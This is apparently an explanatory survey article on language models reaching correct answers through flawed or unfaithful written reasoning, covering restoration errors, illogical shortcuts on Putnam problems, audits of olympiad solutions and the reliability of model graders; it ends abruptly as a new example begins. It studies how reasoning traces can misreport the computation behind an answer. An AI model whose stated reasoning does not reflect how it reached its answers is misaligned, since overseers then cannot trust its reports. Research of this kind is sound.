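# Correct answers from faulty written reasoning in language models

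## What it means for a right answer to follow wrong steps

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When given an arithmetic or logic problem, most current models write out intermediate steps before stating an answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or the trace. Writing a trace often makes the answer more accurate, and it gives people something to check. Checking sometimes shows that the final answer is right even though one of the steps is false or the steps don't establish the answer.

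Research describes two ways a right answer can follow wrong steps. In a silent correction, the written reasoning contains a mistake that the model never mentions, but the final answer is still right. In an illogical shortcut, the model presents a conclusion as derived from earlier steps that do not support it; the best-known cases come from competition mathematics. In both cases, the answer may have come from the written reasoning, from unwritten computation inside the network, or from memory of the training data.

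Suppose a model is asked how many apples remain when a shop has 12 crates of 8 apples and sells 30. The correct working is 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 30 = 66. If the model writes "12 × 8 = 86" and then answers 66, it cannot have got that answer by correctly subtracting 30 from the 86 it wrote, because 86 − 30 = 56.

### Two routes from the question to the answer

For every token, the network makes one forward pass. It takes in all the text so far, question and trace together, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the text, and the next pass begins. With the notation of *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025), and leaving out the task instruction, the probability of a trace C and an answer A given a question Q is

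$$p(C, A \mid Q) = p(C \mid Q)\; p(A \mid Q, C)$$

Each factor is a product over tokens, and every token depends on the question and on all the tokens before it. The second factor therefore conditions the answer on both the question and the trace. If the answer depended on the trace alone, the factor would be p(A | C), but nothing in the design of an ordinary language model enforces that. When the network is about to write the number of apples, it still has access to the 12, the 8 and the 30, as much as to the 86.

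So the question can affect the answer by two routes. It can lead to the written step "86", which then leads to the answer, or it can lead to the answer directly. A single forward pass can use both routes at once. This account is slightly simplified. Later passes draw on the hidden states at each earlier position, which are the vectors of numbers that the network computed there, and the hidden states at "86" may hold information that the two digits do not.

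*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents the possibilities as causal graphs over the instruction, the trace and the answer. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the trace and only the trace shapes the answer. In a common-cause graph, the instruction shapes both and the trace has no effect on the answer, so the written steps are an explanation added to a conclusion the network reached separately. In full connection, the instruction and the trace both shape the answer. In isolation, neither does, and the answer comes from the question itself or from chance.

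To tell the graphs apart, the team changed one variable, held the other fixed and looked for a significant change in accuracy. Putting random digits in the trace cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on school word problems from 74% to 2%, but its accuracy on addition of long numbers only fell from 78% to 76%. The model therefore relied on its written steps in the first task and hardly at all in the second. GPT-3.5 is a 2023 model, so these figures are out of date, but the method is still useful. However, the team reworded the instruction and planted suggested answers in it without changing the question. This limitation matters for the apples example because a "causal chain" result does not show that the network ignored the numbers in the question.

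Reasoning models write a long trace in a separate thinking section, often with false starts and checks, and then an answer section, which usually contains its own short worked solution. Some providers show users only a summary of the thinking. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) adds the thinking section to the graphs as a fourth variable. In DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, random content in the thinking section left accuracy on addition almost unchanged (99.6% to 99.4%), while random content in the answer section's steps cut it to 27.8%. The thinking may still have affected the final line through those steps, but the experiment could not detect this because the team held the steps fixed while scrambling the thinking. The result covers only the direct effect of the thinking on the final line, which was tiny.

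### Valid, faithful and useful traces

Three properties of a trace are easy to confuse. A trace is valid if each step is true and follows from the question and the earlier steps. It is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. It is useful if writing it helps the model get the answer.

The apples example shows that validity and faithfulness are separate properties. If a model has memorized the answer 66 from a textbook and writes "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 30 = 66" without using those steps to reach it, the trace is valid but unfaithful. If the network instead miscalculates the product as 86, subtracts 30 and answers 56, writing each value as it goes, the trace is invalid but faithful, because it accurately reports bad reasoning. A wrong line can also be useful. "12 × 8 = 86" has the wrong number in it, but it still lays out the plan, which is to calculate a product and then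 subtract something from it.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates two aspects of a trace's usefulness. Removing the trace tests whether the model needs it, and inserting an error tests whether the trace constrains what comes next even when it is wrong. A model could fail a long problem without written steps and still override one bad line in them. A current model doesn't need a trace for the apple problem, so it can get the answer directly from the question. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes the extreme cases as "bypass regimes", in which a model writes a plausible trace but its answer barely depends on it.

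Papers differ on whether a faithful trace must also be correct, and this changes what a reported rate of unfaithfulness means. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) called a trace faithful only if it was procedurally correct and also reflected the model's decision process. Under that definition, the line "12 × 8 = 86" is enough to make a trace unfaithful. The revision under the same title (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions: the steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must causally depend on them, they must disclose the critical causes, and they should be sound. But it also calls soundness "not a strict requirement", because the model can itself reason incorrectly. This position is better, though it is hard to reconcile with the revision's statement that the conditions are jointly necessary. Under the instructions for graders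 in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), too, a trace with a wrong intermediate conclusion can be faithful, and a trace that is correct throughout can be unfaithful.

Other papers define faithfulness without reference to what happens inside the network. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a trace faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for its conclusion, which amounts to validity. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) defines an "unfaithfulness gap" as final-answer accuracy minus the accuracy of the whole written sequence. The apple trace would add to that gap regardless of what had happened inside the network. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, measures faithfulness to those documents, so a true fact from the model's memory can count as an unfaithful step.

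### Rival explanations for the 66

Several quite different histories could lie behind a right answer after "12 × 8 = 86".

| Explanation | The apple case | What would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken correction | "86. No, 12 × 8 is 96. 96 − 30 = 66." | The text names the mistake and repairs it |
| Quiet repair in the text | "12 × 8 = 86", and two lines later "96 − 30 = 66" | The right value appears in writing, without comment, before the answer |
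| Repair inside the network | "12 × 8 = 86. The answer is 66." | The answer stays right with fresh numbers; hidden states carry 96, and changing them changes the answer |
| Cancelling error | "12 × 8 = 86. 86 − 20 = 66." | The written lines do lead to 66; restoring the 30 should turn the answer into 56 |
| Harmless error | The question asks only whether more than 50 remain: "86 − 30 = 56, so yes." | Carrying the error forward by hand gives the same verdict |
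| Recall | The problem, with its answer, was in the training data | The model gives 66 without any trace, and fails or still says 66 when the numbers change |
| Guess | "12 × 8 = 86. The answer is 66." | Repeated runs from the same wrong line scatter over several answers |
| Reasoning not shown | The thinking section has 96; the reader sees only 86 | The full text contains the missing step |

A careful reader can recognise a spoken correction, a quiet repair, a cancelling error or a harmless error from the text alone. But internal repair, recall and guessing can produce the same text, and the reader then can't tell which of them occurred.

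The obvious way to guard against recall is to change the problem's numbers. If the model is given 13 crates of 7 apples with 40 sold, and a wrong product is inserted, an answer memorised for the original problem won't help it reach 51. But a model can also recall a single step. In the original problem, a model without the correct written product may recall that 12 × 8 is 96 and then subtract. Whether to call that memory or computation is partly a matter of taste, but it differs from recalling the final answer, 66, because the model still has to do the subtraction somewhere.

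Luck needs a different check, which is to sample many continuations, because each run is one random draw from the probabilities the network produces. If a hundred continuations from the same wrong line gave 56 ninety times and 66 twice, the two 66s would be too few to support a theory. The 66 might also come from a slip in the tens column of 86 − 30. A blind guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, removed easily guessable questions from their tests on competition problems.

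Arcuschin and colleagues present a Claude 3.5 Sonnet response as an example of silent correction. In the problem, Bernadette's drive to a film premiere takes 16 minutes, Wayne's takes 4, and she wants to arrive 5 minutes before him. The model first wrote, wrongly, that Bernadette must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives. In the next step, it listed the 16 minutes and the 5 minutes, gave 21, and then wrote 21 − 4 = 17, the right answer. The model never retracted the 9, but it wrote down everything needed to reach 17. The correction therefore happened in the text and gives no particular reason to suspect a hidden calculation.

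Another of their examples is closer to a harmless error. A heroine can throw a javelin 1,200 feet and a dragon's flames reach 1,000 feet, and the question is how far outside the flames she can stand and still hit the dragon. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that standing at least 1 foot outside the range would be safe, then subtracted and answered 200. An evaluator model marked the remark as a mistake, though it also wrote that the remark played no role in the calculation. The remark may not even be false. To exclude harmless errors, Yee and colleagues checked by hand that each error they planted would have changed the final answer if the model had carried it forward.

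In *GRACE*, about half of the traces with an unfaithful step still end correctly, and the appendix illustrates two other ways this can happen. In one example, the model uses remembered knowledge instead of the supplied text, and that knowledge happens to agree with the expected answer. In the other, the model partly identifies the problem in a later step and adjusts its conclusion, but the earlier errors stay in the trace.

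When a right answer follows a wrong step, the explanation may lie in written reasoning that the reader never sees, a possibility that usually gets too little attention. A model may write "wait, 12 × 8 is 96" in its thinking section, and the summary may leave that line out. The answer section may also miscopy that product as 86 and then give the correct final answer, 66, copied from earlier text. In both cases the answer came from written steps, but to a reader without the full record, the model seems to have corrected an error without writing the correction down.

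### "Restoration errors" and the standard inference

Many papers call the silent pattern a restoration error. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Faith and Fate*, where they tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multi-digit multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a dynamic-programming problem. They represented each correct solution as a graph, with values as nodes and edges showing which values are used to compute others. They compared this graph, node by node, with the graph from the model's written working.

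Each node faces two checks. Its value is correct if it matches the true graph. Its computation is correct if the stated operation, applied to the values that the model itself had written, gives the value that the model wrote next. A node that passes both, along with all its ancestors, is fully correct. The rest fall into three classes:

- A local error has correct inputs and an incorrect computation, as when 12 and 8 give 86.
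- A propagation error has a correct computation on an incorrect input, as when 86 − 30 gives 56.
- A restoration error has a correct value and an incorrect computation, as when 86 − 30 gives 66.

Read literally, this scheme also covers the cancelling error. In "86 − 20 = 66", the subtraction is correct but its input is wrong, so the 66 is a propagation error that happens to have the right value. The definition describes only the values on the page, not how they got there. Later uses also imply a process, as when Arcuschin and colleagues describe a model that makes an error and "silently corrects it".

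Dziri and colleagues, who named restoration errors, took them as a sign of memorisation. They interpreted in the same way the related finding that 82.3% of GPT's correct products of four-digit and two-digit numbers came with at least one error in the working. They suggested that pairs of inputs and outputs may be common in the training data while the intermediate steps are rare. They had no access to the models' activations, and they acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation between what a model wrote and the text before it. Their evidence therefore could not rule out internal repair.

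The inference that has since become standard goes further. It treats the trace as a report of how the model reached its answer. The reported steps give 56 but the model answered 66, so the report is false and something unwritten produced the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the process behind the answer "must differ from the stated reasoning". Barez and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such cases indicate that models used computational pathways absent from their written steps; the 2026 version says that they "potentially" did. Both versions use the example of a triangle whose hypotenuse a model first gives as 16 and later, without comment, as 13. This example is not ideal for showing internal correction, because the triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 is one of the most familiar in school mathematics and a model could easily supply the 13 from memory.

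Both versions also cite Arcuschin and colleagues as having documented silent corrections. In an appendix of negative results, the team's 2026 paper reports no evidence of restoration errors apart from cases of likely contamination, meaning test problems that were already in the training data. The team did flag candidates and thinks that better evaluation might find real ones, but for now the citation provides weaker support than it seems to.

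The inference from recovery to unfaithfulness fails at different points for different explanations. With a spoken correction, the written steps include the repair and lead to 66. With a cancelling error, the steps also lead to 66, through two mistakes, and the trace may be an accurate record of a bad calculation. With a harmless error, the answer still follows from the steps. Yee and colleagues made part of this point when they noted that researchers generally take recovery from an error to show unfaithfulness, even though a model could state the error and fix it openly.

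A quiet repair in the text is harder to judge. The line "96 − 30 = 66" accounts for the answer, but the trace doesn't say that the 96 replaces the 86, or perhaps where the 96 came from. If the reader can't see some of the reasoning, the inference fails for a different reason, because the answer was compared with an incomplete copy of the trace. And if the model reached 66 by luck, the written steps don't explain the answer, but there was no hidden derivation to conceal.

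In the remaining cases, internal repair and recall, the written steps do not account for the answer, but "unfaithful" may still be too strong a word. A model produces a trace over many forward passes. The pass that wrote "86" may have computed 86, and a later pass may have computed 96 afresh from the question. Each line would then accurately record a computation, but the trace would omit the recalculation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue for this distinction between an incomplete trace and an unfaithful one. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and separated each hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Traces that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its influence. Hints are not arithmetic mistakes, so the result does not transfer directly, but the distinction between incomplete and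 unfaithful traces still applies.

A single override does not show that the written steps generally have no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues describe redundant pathways in language models, where one pathway can take over when another is blocked. A model that ignores a written 86 and recalculates the product from the crate figures may, on an ordinary run, simply use the written product when it is correctly given as 96.

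## Audits of unedited solutions

The simplest way to look for correct answers with faulty reasoning is to have a model solve problems, keep the solutions with correct final answers, and check their steps line by line. Researchers call a solution a false positive if its final answer is right but its reasoning is unsound. Because nobody has edited the solutions, this kind of audit can measure how often false positives occur on their own. Graders see only the text, so they can establish that the written steps don't support the answer, but they usually can't tell where the answer came from.

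### How often the working is flawed

Most of the audits use competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer but a person has to read the reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions to Chinese, international and online olympiad problems. Mathematics graduate students read them in three rounds, with a different reader each time, and accepted a solution only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) recruited seven evaluators, all former olympiad medallists or people with doctoral-level training, to grade solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, which the researchers had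 trained with a reward only for correct final answers. They then gave 32 selected questions to four leading models of the time, and human annotators graded those solutions too.

| Audit | Models | Problems | Right answers with flawed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | 146 competition problems with a definite answer | 59 of 117 (50%) |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, o1, o1-mini, o3-mini | IMO shortlist problems with a definite answer | 86% to 100%, depending on the model |
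| Mang and colleagues, small model | Qwen3-4B, trained on final answers | Four benchmarks, from school competitions to olympiads | 152 of 403 (38%) |
| Mang and colleagues, selected questions | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | 32 questions that had tripped up the small model | 4 of 29, 8 of 27, 11 of 26, 12 of 25 |

Problem difficulty explains a good part of the spread. Mang and colleagues' annotators also graded a second version of the small model, trained with rewards for sound steps. Across the two versions, they found flaws in 14% of the solutions with right answers on MATH, a set of school competition problems, but in 41% to 53% on three other competition sets. In Guo and colleagues' audit, the models got 13 IMO problems right, but none of the 13 solutions was sound. Working out the answer is often the shortest way to get it on an easy problem, but on a hard one, a model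 may be able to guess the answer from a few small cases without being able to prove it.

The near-total failure that Mahdavi and colleagues report should be interpreted with some caution. DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer to 63% of the problems that called for a final answer, the highest rate of the five models, but none of those solutions was fully correct. Among the solutions with right answers from o1 and o3-mini, 12.5% and 14.3% were fully correct, respectively. But these percentages could reflect just 8 and 14 right answers, and a solution with some of the essential steps still counted as a failure.

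Sampling more solutions doesn't remove the problem. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models write up to 256 solutions per problem, then picked one with a reward model, a second network trained to score solutions. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether a program checked only the answers or people checked the whole solution, but the gap between the two measures persisted. The false positive rate, the share of automatically accepted answers that human graders reject, rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. On the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the rate was higher for a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters than for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion, because the Llama model skipped more steps and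 made more logical errors.

The rate was also much higher under pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. This would be expected if some right answers are lucky, since each extra attempt gives the model another chance to reach one by luck.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a correct answer with almost no working. The AIME problem defines a sum Sₙ over pairs of subsets and asks for S₂₀₂₂/S₂₀₂₁ as a fraction p/q in lowest terms, then for the remainder when p + q is divided by 1,000. Llama 3.1 70B wrote seven headed steps that announce a plan (derive a formula, simplify it, calculate the ratio), carried out none of the calculations, and answered 245. This is correct, since p + q is 20,426,245. A blind guess would be right about one time in a thousand. Recall seems likelier, because AIME problems and answers circulate online, but the written solution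 doesn't show how the model got the answer.

The table's figures for the leading models come from questions where unsound working can lead to the right answer. Mang and colleagues ran the small model 32 times on each question and kept the question only if at least one run reached the right answer and every solution that did so was flawed. GPT-5's 4 out of 29 is therefore not an estimate of how often its solutions are flawed in general. The samples are also small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6% to 31% for GPT-5 and about 30% to 67% for o4-mini (12 out of 25). Each model answered each question only once.

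The failures that Mang and colleagues describe on these questions are mostly gaps in rigour. One problem asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangular array of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 noticed that a quantity they were tracking had the same value at 21 as at 1, and claimed without proof that it repeats. It does repeat, because row n adds up to 2ⁿ − n, whose last digit has a cycle of 20. In a geometry problem with four points on a line, all the models overlooked that the points could lie in different orders. The models spotted a pattern or considered one case, and that happened to be enough to get the correct answer.

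### Six kinds of flaw

Mang and colleagues collected 680 solutions by the small model, four for each of 170 questions, to find out how faulty written reasoning leads to correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of failure types from these solutions. Four annotators with substantial training in mathematics then checked each solution and assigned the flawed ones to a type or to "other". They did not count a slip as a flaw if the model openly corrected it, as in "1 + 1 = 3, wait, 1 + 1 = 2". The team revised the list, and the final version has six types.

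| Type | Example | Count | Does the answer need a source outside the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0; the solution is x = 2 | 34 | No |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 | No, though the choice of method may have one |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes that it always is | 21 | No |
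| Miracle step | After some confused steps, writes x = 1003 with no justification | 21 | Yes |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral; the largest triangle happens to be | 18 | Possibly, for the assumption |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 | No |

In most of these cases, the written reasoning explains how the model got its answer. Dividing by x leads to x = 2 whether or not the model first rules out zero, and a sign error doesn't affect the answer when the question asks for an absolute value. With inductive overgeneralisation, the written examples are too few to prove the rule, but they explain why the model settled on it. These solutions would lose marks in an exam, but they give no particular reason to suspect a calculation that the model didn't write down.

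In one case from Mang and colleagues, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model treated each of the three operations as a full round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Two rounds return any point to its original position, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six. The model's wrong method therefore gave the correct answer, (−7, −1), though the model never mentioned this property.

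Some apparent coincidences may not be entirely accidental. In another example from the team's instructions to its grading model, the student must add the numerator and denominator of a probability. The correct fraction is 7/22 and the faulty derivation gives 9/20, but both sums are 29. Over many attempts, errors like this will sometimes produce the right answer, and an audit of correct answers includes only those cases. But if a model is already likely to answer 29 for other reasons, it might also drift towards a derivation that gives 29. A single solution is not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

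Unverified assumptions are harder to classify. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B assumed that the expression equals 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and the answer 17. It then confirmed that this polynomial satisfies the condition, but did not show that no other polynomial gives a larger value. The written steps lead from the assumption to 17 but omit the reason for choosing the assumption, which might be a rule of thumb about extreme cases, a memory of a similar problem, or some unwritten work.

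Only miracle steps clearly require a source outside the visible derivation, and they make up 21 of the 131 classified flaws, or 16%. The category includes illogical shortcuts, where an answer appears after a few inconclusive steps, and silent corrections. In an example of a silent correction from the grading model's instructions, a solution sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and gives the correct value, x = 73, in the next line. The team had the small model's full output, so a hidden thinking section can't explain these cases, but the answers could still have come from recall, guessing or computation inside the network. Mang and colleagues favour recall, partly because the model could often produce the same answers without any written reasoning.

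### How far to trust the graders

People who check solutions carefully agree fairly well. In *GRACE*, the benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, pairs of annotators independently labelled every step. Their agreement on whether a step was supported reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A fifth person resolved the disputes. Mang and colleagues dropped four problems because the annotators could not follow or judge the solutions. This is sensible, but it removes hard cases, where flawed working is most common.

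Models have been much less reliable as graders. Mahdavi and colleagues gave the five models correct solutions from an olympiad website and incorrect model-written ones with obvious fallacies to grade. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 48% of the correct solutions and 43% of the incorrect ones, and o1 accepted more of the incorrect solutions (39%) than of the correct ones (31%). When the models had to pick the correct solution from a pair, their accuracy ranged from 46% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

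Later models are better at spotting flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human graders on 859 solutions with right answers. Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people had marked as flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 that people had accepted. The team writes that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations, but in the team's own data 93 of its 388 accusations, or 24%, were wrong. The reported precision of 98.1% is the share of solutions passed by Gemini that people also passed, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini's accusations were right.

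False alarms distort the measured flaw rate most when flaws are rare. On MATH, human graders found flaws in 44 of 316 solutions with right answers, and Gemini flagged all 44 along with 50 sound ones. Relying on Gemini alone would have given a flaw rate of 30% instead of 14%. On the olympiad problems, Gemini's count was much closer to the human one, with 136 solutions flagged compared with the 124 that people rejected.

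Finding the exact step that went wrong is harder than rejecting a whole solution. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small or low-cost models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a benchmark of reasoning with known errors. The models identified the first error 58% to 67% of the time, and telling them the correct answer made no consistent difference. In *GRACE*, the best checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. That test is deliberately hard, because it uses traces on which three other models had disagreed.

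A program can check models' proofs if they are written in a formal notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models released since late 2024 on tasks that include writing, checking and completing such proofs. Their checker tolerates small notation errors and locates the first substantive error. They found very rapid progress, and that leading models often had a good overall plan for a proof but made mistakes in carrying it out. The results don't include a false positive rate because a proof task has no separate final answer that a model could get right by luck.

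The same study found that models often wrote a faulty inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference when it was presented on its own. A wrong line in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information needed to detect the error. In principle, a later step could use that information without any mention of it in the text. This makes silent correction plausible but does not show that it occurred, because the models judged the inference in a separate run, in response to a different question.

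### Why the rates can't be compared directly

Even with perfect graders, the audits would disagree because they count different things as flaws. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow. Wang and colleagues let annotators overlook minor errors that didn't affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues counted these as a separate category, irrelevant errors. Irrelevant errors and neglected preconditions together make up 37% of the flaws in Mang and colleagues' classification.

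The rules are also hard to apply consistently. One solution that Wang and colleagues list as a false positive requires the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model gave the sum as about 3.32, when it is about 3.85. An annotator could have accepted the solution under their own rule, because the whole-number part is 3 either way.

A step missing from a reasoning model's solution may have been present in its thinking. Mang and colleagues' annotators found o4-mini's solutions so terse that they were hard to assess, and the team suspects that this raised the model's flaw rate. OpenAI doesn't show the full thinking of such models, so readers can't check it for the missing steps. One of the most common faults in Mahdavi and colleagues' audit was a claim introduced with words like "it is easy to show" but given no argument. After reading the thinking sections of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, the team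 suggested that this often happens because models have trouble choosing which parts of their working to put in the final solution. Some apparent gaps in reasoning may therefore come from poor editing of a longer written argument.

Percentages can be hard to compare even within one paper. Guo and colleagues' headline figures are 80.1% correct answers and 39.7% sound reasoning. The second figure is 58 sound solutions out of all 146 problems, including those with wrong answers. As a share of the 117 right answers, it is 49.6%. They also write that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset used to train other models, contain flaws, but their results table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with sound reasoning. If the table is correct, the flawed share is 42.3%.

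*GRACE* reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one step unsupported by the supplied documents still reached the correct answer. This much-quoted figure is the probability of a right answer given a flaw, whereas the mathematics audits estimate the probability of a flaw given a right answer. The first probability doesn't determine the second. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces and gets 900 answers right. If 40 traces are flawed and 20 of those end correctly, half of the flawed traces have right answers, but only about 2% of the right answers have flawed working. If instead the model gets 500 answers right, and 600 traces are flawed, of which 300 end correctly, half of the flawed traces still have right answers, but 60% of the right answers have flawed working.

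The 437 traces behind the *GRACE* figure are not a random sample either, for the same reason that its test of checkers is so hard. They come from ten models, mostly open ones with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The share of unsupported steps ranges from an average of 24% for the three larger open models to 58% for GPT-4o-mini. The benchmark also counts true facts recalled from memory as flaws, which a mathematics grader would not do.

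The four leading models that Mang and colleagues tested were the versions available in September 2025, and Mahdavi and colleagues tested older ones. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so these percentages are better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is in current models.

### Silent correction on its own

False positives include far more than silent corrections, so Arcuschin and colleagues searched separately for silent corrections, or restoration errors, in unedited solutions to MATH and to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The rates were 0 to 0.12% on GSM8K and 0.44% to 2.07% on MATH. In Mang and colleagues' audit, people found some flaw in 14% of right answers on MATH. The two studies used different models and graders, but the gap is large enough to suggest that silent corrections account for only a small part of flawed working.

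Even these rates may be too high. The team's examples include the film-premiere and javelin problems, neither of which requires a hidden repair. If the true rate is about one in a thousand, an evaluator that wrongly flags one sound solution in a thousand will produce about as many false cases as real ones. But evaluators can also miss real cases, so the true rates could be higher.

The 2026 version of the paper counts the search as a negative result because memorised test problems could explain the cases it found. This is plausible because GSM8K and MATH date from 2021, and their problems and solutions are widely available online. A memorised answer comes from outside the written steps, but it doesn't show whether the network can detect an error and recalculate without writing anything down, which is the more interesting possibility.

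A low rate of silent corrections could also mean either that a model rarely corrects its mistakes silently or that it rarely makes mistakes, and this kind of audit can't distinguish the two. Suppose one model makes a mistake in one solution out of 500 and silently corrects every mistake, while another makes a mistake in one solution out of five and silently corrects one mistake in a hundred. Both would show silent corrections in 0.2% of their solutions.

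## Illogical shortcuts in competition mathematics

The search for silent corrections in unedited solutions found almost no convincing cases. Arcuschin and colleagues had more success finding illogical shortcuts when they moved to harder problems. A shortcut counts only if the solution never acknowledges the faulty logic and the model classifies the same step as illogical in a separate session. The second condition helps to exclude mistakes that the model couldn't have recognised.

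### The Putnam study

The problems come from the Putnam, a very hard annual competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The team started with 326 problems that had solutions attached and tried to remove those with easily guessed answers. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge, from each problem and its solution, whether reaching the right conclusion would be strong evidence of solving the problem, which left 215 problems. The filter probably kept too many, because its instructions treated any correct numerical answer as strong evidence, and some Putnam answers are as simple as 2.

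Three developers each supplied one thinking model (a reasoning model, in the terms used so far) and one ordinary model. Their responses went through three stages:

1. An evaluator model kept only the responses with the right final answer.
2. It split each response into steps and picked out the critical ones, which establish something that the final answer needs. Dead ends and repeated checks didn't count.
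3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in thinking mode, answered eight yes/no questions about a step. Some of them asked whether the answer rests on the step, whether a different approach later replaces it, and whether a later step says or implies that it was wrong. Others tested the mathematics and the logic.

If all eight answers matched the pattern for a shortcut, one author reviewed the response by hand. The team later repeated the automatic part with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

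| Model | Right answers out of 215 | Confirmed shortcuts | Reported rate | Flagged by the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% | 24 of 69 (34.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% | 26 of 114 (22.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% | 22 of 79 (27.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 172 | 2 | 1.2% | 17 of 172 (9.9%) |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 8.7% | 22 of 51 (43.1%) |
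| QwQ 32B Preview, thinking | 115 | 1 | 2.4% | 19 of 115 (16.5%) |

The reported rates for the two Qwen models appear to have swapped denominators. Qwen 72B's rate of 8.7% matches 10 out of 115, but 115 is QwQ's number of right answers. QwQ's rate of 2.4% matches 1 out of 41, but 41 is Qwen 72B's number. Swapping the denominators back gives 24% for Qwen 72B and 0.9% for QwQ. Elsewhere the paper lists 51 right answers for Qwen 72B, which would make its rate 20%. In either case, Qwen 72B, not Claude, has the highest rate of the six models. The team suspects that some of Qwen 72B's cases come from incompetence.

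The thinking model has the lower rate in all three pairs, although the counts are small. The 95% confidence interval for Claude is 10% to 29% without thinking and 1% to 9% with it.

The second judge flagged 130 responses, almost four times the 34 that the reviewer confirmed from the first judge's flags, but nobody appears to have reviewed the 130. The team reports an average gap between ordinary and thinking models of 17.1 percentage points with the first judge and 18.7 with the second. Neither the published nor the corrected rates of confirmed shortcuts give a gap of 17.1 points, so the team probably compared raw flags for both judges. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of steps, but they would agree on 98% even if each flagged 1% of steps and they never flagged the same one.

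Unreviewed flags are a poor guide to the true rate of illogical shortcuts. The first judge flagged 28 of 476 steps (5.9%) in Qwen 72B's solutions, but it also flagged 73 of 2,817 steps (2.6%) in human solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The team suspects that the human solutions looked like shortcuts because they were terse. Manual review of the flagged steps can remove such false alarms, but it can't find shortcuts that the judge missed.

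How to interpret the thinking models' results also depends on which text the judge read. An example from Claude's thinking mode has the headings and finished prose of an answer section. DeepSeek-R1's solutions have about 8 graded steps each, fewer than the 12 of DeepSeek V3, which has no thinking section. R1's thinking on a Putnam problem would normally contain far more than 8 steps, so the judge probably read its answer sections. It is less clear what the judge read for Claude, whose solutions have about 33 steps in thinking mode and 18 without. If the judge read only answer sections, the lower rates for thinking models may mean only that their final write-ups are better.

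### What the missing argument looks like

One problem from the December 2024 exam asks for all positive integers n such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ for some positive integers a, b and c. The only answer is n = 1.

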